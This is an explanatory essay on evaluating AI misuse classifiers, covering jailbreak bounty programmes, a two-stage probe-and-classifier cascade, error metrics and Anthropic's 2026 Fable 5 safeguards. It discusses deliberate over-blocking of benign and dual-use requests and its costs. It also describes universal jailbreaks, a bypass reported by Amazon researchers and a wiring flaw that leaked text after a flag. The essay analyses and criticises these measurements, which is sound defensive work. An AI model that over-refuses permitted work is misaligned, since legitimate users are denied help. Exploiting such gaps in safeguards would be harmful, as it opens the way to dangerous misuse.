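Someone who wants a forbidden answer can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 50% at the sixteenth attempt. Real attempts aren't independent, because a person may repeat the same hopeless idea, or may learn from each refusal and do much better than independent attempts would. Average recall on a fixed set doesn't measure how often repeated attempts succeed, so developers pay people to try to get forbidden answers.

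A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's main concern is the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert would need reliable, detailed answers about nearly all of them. In their simple model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For ten independent steps, the chance of succeeding at all of them is 0.6%. A single miss by a detector can therefore be much less serious than it looks in a recall figure, while a universal jailbreak makes every step available at once.

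The researchers tested the prototype by inviting 405 people to a bounty programme that paid up to $15,000. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, and none of them got answers to all ten test questions with one strategy. But the prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result couldn't show that a deployable system would resist attacks equally well.

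Anthropic then opened a later version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions to get past. The 339 participants who got past at least one spent about 3,700 hours trying and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week, so their score on any fixed test set would have been the same on the first day as on the last.

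Conditions in the demo favoured the attackers in two ways. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying the instructions out. Anthropic also didn't act on what it saw, whereas on a live service it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers. Recall on single attempts therefore has some value even when persistent attackers eventually succeed, because someone who needs hundreds of attempts, most of them flagged, gives Anthropic evidence to investigate.

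The number of misses also depends on the grading standard. In the bounty programme, an answer passed if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an answer from a model without safeguards. By that standard, nine of the 113 reports answered more than six of the ten questions. When the researchers required the same level of detail as the unguarded model, no report answered more than five.

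One apparent success came from an error in how engineers had connected the system's parts, not from the classifiers' judgement. After the output classifier flagged an answer, participants could still receive up to 128 more tokens (roughly, word fragments). Those cases would have counted as true positives in a table of flags and labels, but testing the whole system showed that the text continued after the flag.

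### What 1,700 hours of testing established

Cunningham and colleagues used similar programmes to compare four systems. They defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions at the half-detail standard. The exchange classifier in the table reads each answer together with its prompt. The cascade screens everything with a small classifier first, and the final system replaces that classifier with a method that needs even less compute. The intervals are calculated from the published counts, as if each attempt were independent.

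| | First generation (rebuilt) | Exchange classifier | Two-stage cascade | Final system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost, first generation = 100 | 100 | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| Refusals on production traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Attempts by testers | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per million attempts | 18.7 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
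| 95% interval | 10.0 to 32.0 | 1.1 to 32.0 | 2.9 to 20.5 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, and no tester found a universal jailbreak for it in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. The evidence that it is more robust than the others is weaker than the ranking suggests. At the first-generation system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The final system clearly uses less computing power, but its refusal rate is higher than that of either of the two intermediate designs.

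Vulnerabilities per attempt are also not a miss rate. The denominator counts every attempt, so a tester who submits a thousand hopeless prompts makes the system look safer. The programmes differed in their questions and payments too, which could change how hard people tried. The time an attacker needs is easier to interpret. The single vulnerability found in the final system took 30 hours to find, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the quickest discovery for every other system took less time. The 30-hour figure comes from only one discovery, so it is not an average.

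Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but expert testers outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A programme in which nobody succeeds therefore shows only what its testers could do in the time they had. Other testers could also find universal jailbreaks for the final system, and nobody can calculate that chance from the 1,736 hours.

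These tests are too slow for choosing among dozens of designs, so the researchers also needed a quick score. GLiGuard's developers used average F1 for this purpose. The researchers instead compared recall at a fixed false positive rate. They set every candidate's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, then counted how many of about 7,000 recorded attack conversations got through. They tuned the weights for combining two classifiers on the same conversations they used to score the combination, which biases the comparison slightly. The bias probably isn't serious, because equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair.

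### Escalating a query instead of refusing it

The final system works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while writing its answer, so running it adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the conversation to a second classifier, a language model trained for the task. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and refuses if the result is too high. The combination works well partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

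During the month of shadow deployment, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, or 55,000 out of every million queries. The system refused 500 of those, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe had flagged. If the probe's flags had led directly to refusals, the system would have refused 110 times as many queries. Anthropic explains that a first stage that escalates can have a higher false positive rate because its mistakes use extra computing time but aren't visible to users.

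A miss at the first stage is harder to correct, because a harmful query that the probe lets through never reaches the second classifier. The whole system's recall therefore can't exceed the first stage's recall. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold in their earlier cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and accepted that about 10% of traffic would go to the second stage.

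F1 would often favour the wrong first stage. Suppose that 100 of a million queries are harmful, and compare two hypothetical screens:

| | Broad screen | Narrow screen |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries flagged | 99 | 80 |
| All queries flagged | 55,000 | 5,000 |
| F1 | 0.004 | 0.031 |

The narrow screen's F1 is nearly nine times as high, but which screen is better depends on what happens to flagged queries, even though the error rates stay the same. If flagged queries are refused, the narrow screen may well be better, since the broad screen turns away 50,000 more queries to stop 19 more harmful ones. If flagged queries get a second check, the broad screen is probably better, because 50,000 extra checks may be worthwhile to avoid missing those 19 at the first stage.

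OpenAI's screening for biology also has two tiers. The first, according to OpenAI's description as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, is a fast classifier that identifies whether a text is about biology. It would have very low precision if it were scored as a detector of harm, because every student's homework question about cells would count as a false positive. But its purpose is to select which texts go to the more expensive classifier.

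### Over-flagging after the launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model was so good at hacking and biology that the company wanted much broader safeguards than before. When its classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. A false positive therefore usually gave the user a weaker answer rather than a refusal, which is a reason to accept more false positives.

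Anthropic said at the launch that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.05%, which was a share of queries. Just under 5% of sessions could correspond to about 0.05% of queries if each session had about 100 queries and flags were independent, or to about 5% of queries if most sessions had only one.

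The average also combined very different user experiences. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knowingly launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Within biology, the classifier was close to the always-flag baseline, so its recall and false positive rate must both have been very high. Most users, however, never asked about biology and so never encountered these blocks.

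Complaints came quickly, including from people sympathetic to the company. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* predicted that the company would reduce false alarms but keep its aggressive approach.

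Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign, and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, since a minor jailbreak may unlock only harmless requests.

The term "false positive" is ambiguous when a developer over-blocks on purpose. Blocking a harmless request that falls within the safety margin is an error if the standard is actual harm, but correct if the standard is the threshold Anthropic chose. Anthropic's classifiers also deliberately block dual-use research, such as work on viruses that could lead to a vaccine or a weapon, so they may turn away a virologist with a legitimate project without adding to the company's count of false positives. A published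 false-positive rate means little unless the developer explains which of these cases it counts.

### The cost of one miss

A miss caused the largest disruption of the summer. Researchers at Amazon reported a way to get past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and on 12 June the US government responded with export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

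Anthropic regards the bypass as minor. In its tests, less capable models, including some from other companies, could find the same software flaws. The company had reason to play down the problem, but its account at least shows that the consequences of a miss can depend on who hears about it as well as on what it makes possible. Recall and the F-score both count a bypass as one false negative, whether it is harmless or catastrophic.

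Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale that would make this distinction. It would score a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale could eventually provide at least rough classes of cost for an expected-cost calculation.

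In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure is the classifier's recall on a single technique that it was trained to stop. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding, but gave no figure for the increase. It also reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but that description includes neither a false positive rate nor a false negative rate.

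The August update to the biology safeguards has the opposite gap. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow more benign uses, retrained the classifier, and measured about 85% fewer biology-related switches to a weaker model. The company checked that the new version would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but published no miss rate. If the old classifier flagged 1,000 biology requests, of which 20 were truly dangerous, the new one would flag about 150, which could include all 20 or none of them.

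Users were almost certainly better off. They got Fable 5's answers to everyday health questions, and when the classifier did fire, the fallback for biology was by then Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one used at launch. The newer fallback made each remaining false positive less harmful to users without changing any of the classifier's rates.

Over-flagging also had a commercial cost. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Losing customers also distorts the measurements, because if the people whose work triggers most of the flags take that work elsewhere, the refusal rate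 falls even though the classifier is no better.

### Charging for blocked requests

By September, Anthropic was charging customers for some of the requests it blocked. According to its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, the aim is to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. If a classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, the customer pays when the block is for biology, help with developing competing AI models, or attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Blocked requests in cybersecurity and in a general category for other harms are free.

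Anthropic charges for blocks only in these three categories because it measures few false positives in them, and a charge makes each false positive more costly to the user. This is a sensible use of separate error rates by category, which a single F1 for the whole set of classifiers would not show.

But the relevant rate for a charge is precision, the share of charged requests that were correctly blocked. The developer guide refers to "low volumes of false positives", and Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* refers to the categories where false positive rates are lowest. Neither guarantees high precision, since correct blocks may be even rarer than false positives, and Anthropic hasn't published the precision of any category. The guide warns that beneficial work in the life sciences can trigger the biology classifier. If the company counts dual-use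 research as correctly blocked, some legitimate researchers will pay for refusals that its statistics record as successes.

At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked prompt of 400 tokens costs less than half a cent. The charge matters more to someone who automates a very large number of attempts or sends very long prompts. It makes repeated attempts more expensive, an effect that recall on a fixed test set doesn't measure.

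### Delaying a release until the classifiers improve

In August, Anthropic said that before the June launch it had to choose between releasing Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier and holding the model back for weeks or months while it built a more precise one. It chose the broad classifier so that people in other fields could use the model in the meantime.

In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that mainly proposes principles for AI legislation. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage.

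The quoted passage gives no number for the standard and leaves unclear whether the classifiers miss too much, flag too much, or both. A classifier falls short when no threshold keeps both error rates acceptable. Broadening the classifier, as Anthropic did in June, burdens people with harmless questions in the blocked fields. Delaying the model affects everyone who would have used it, as well as Anthropic, which loses sales while it waits.
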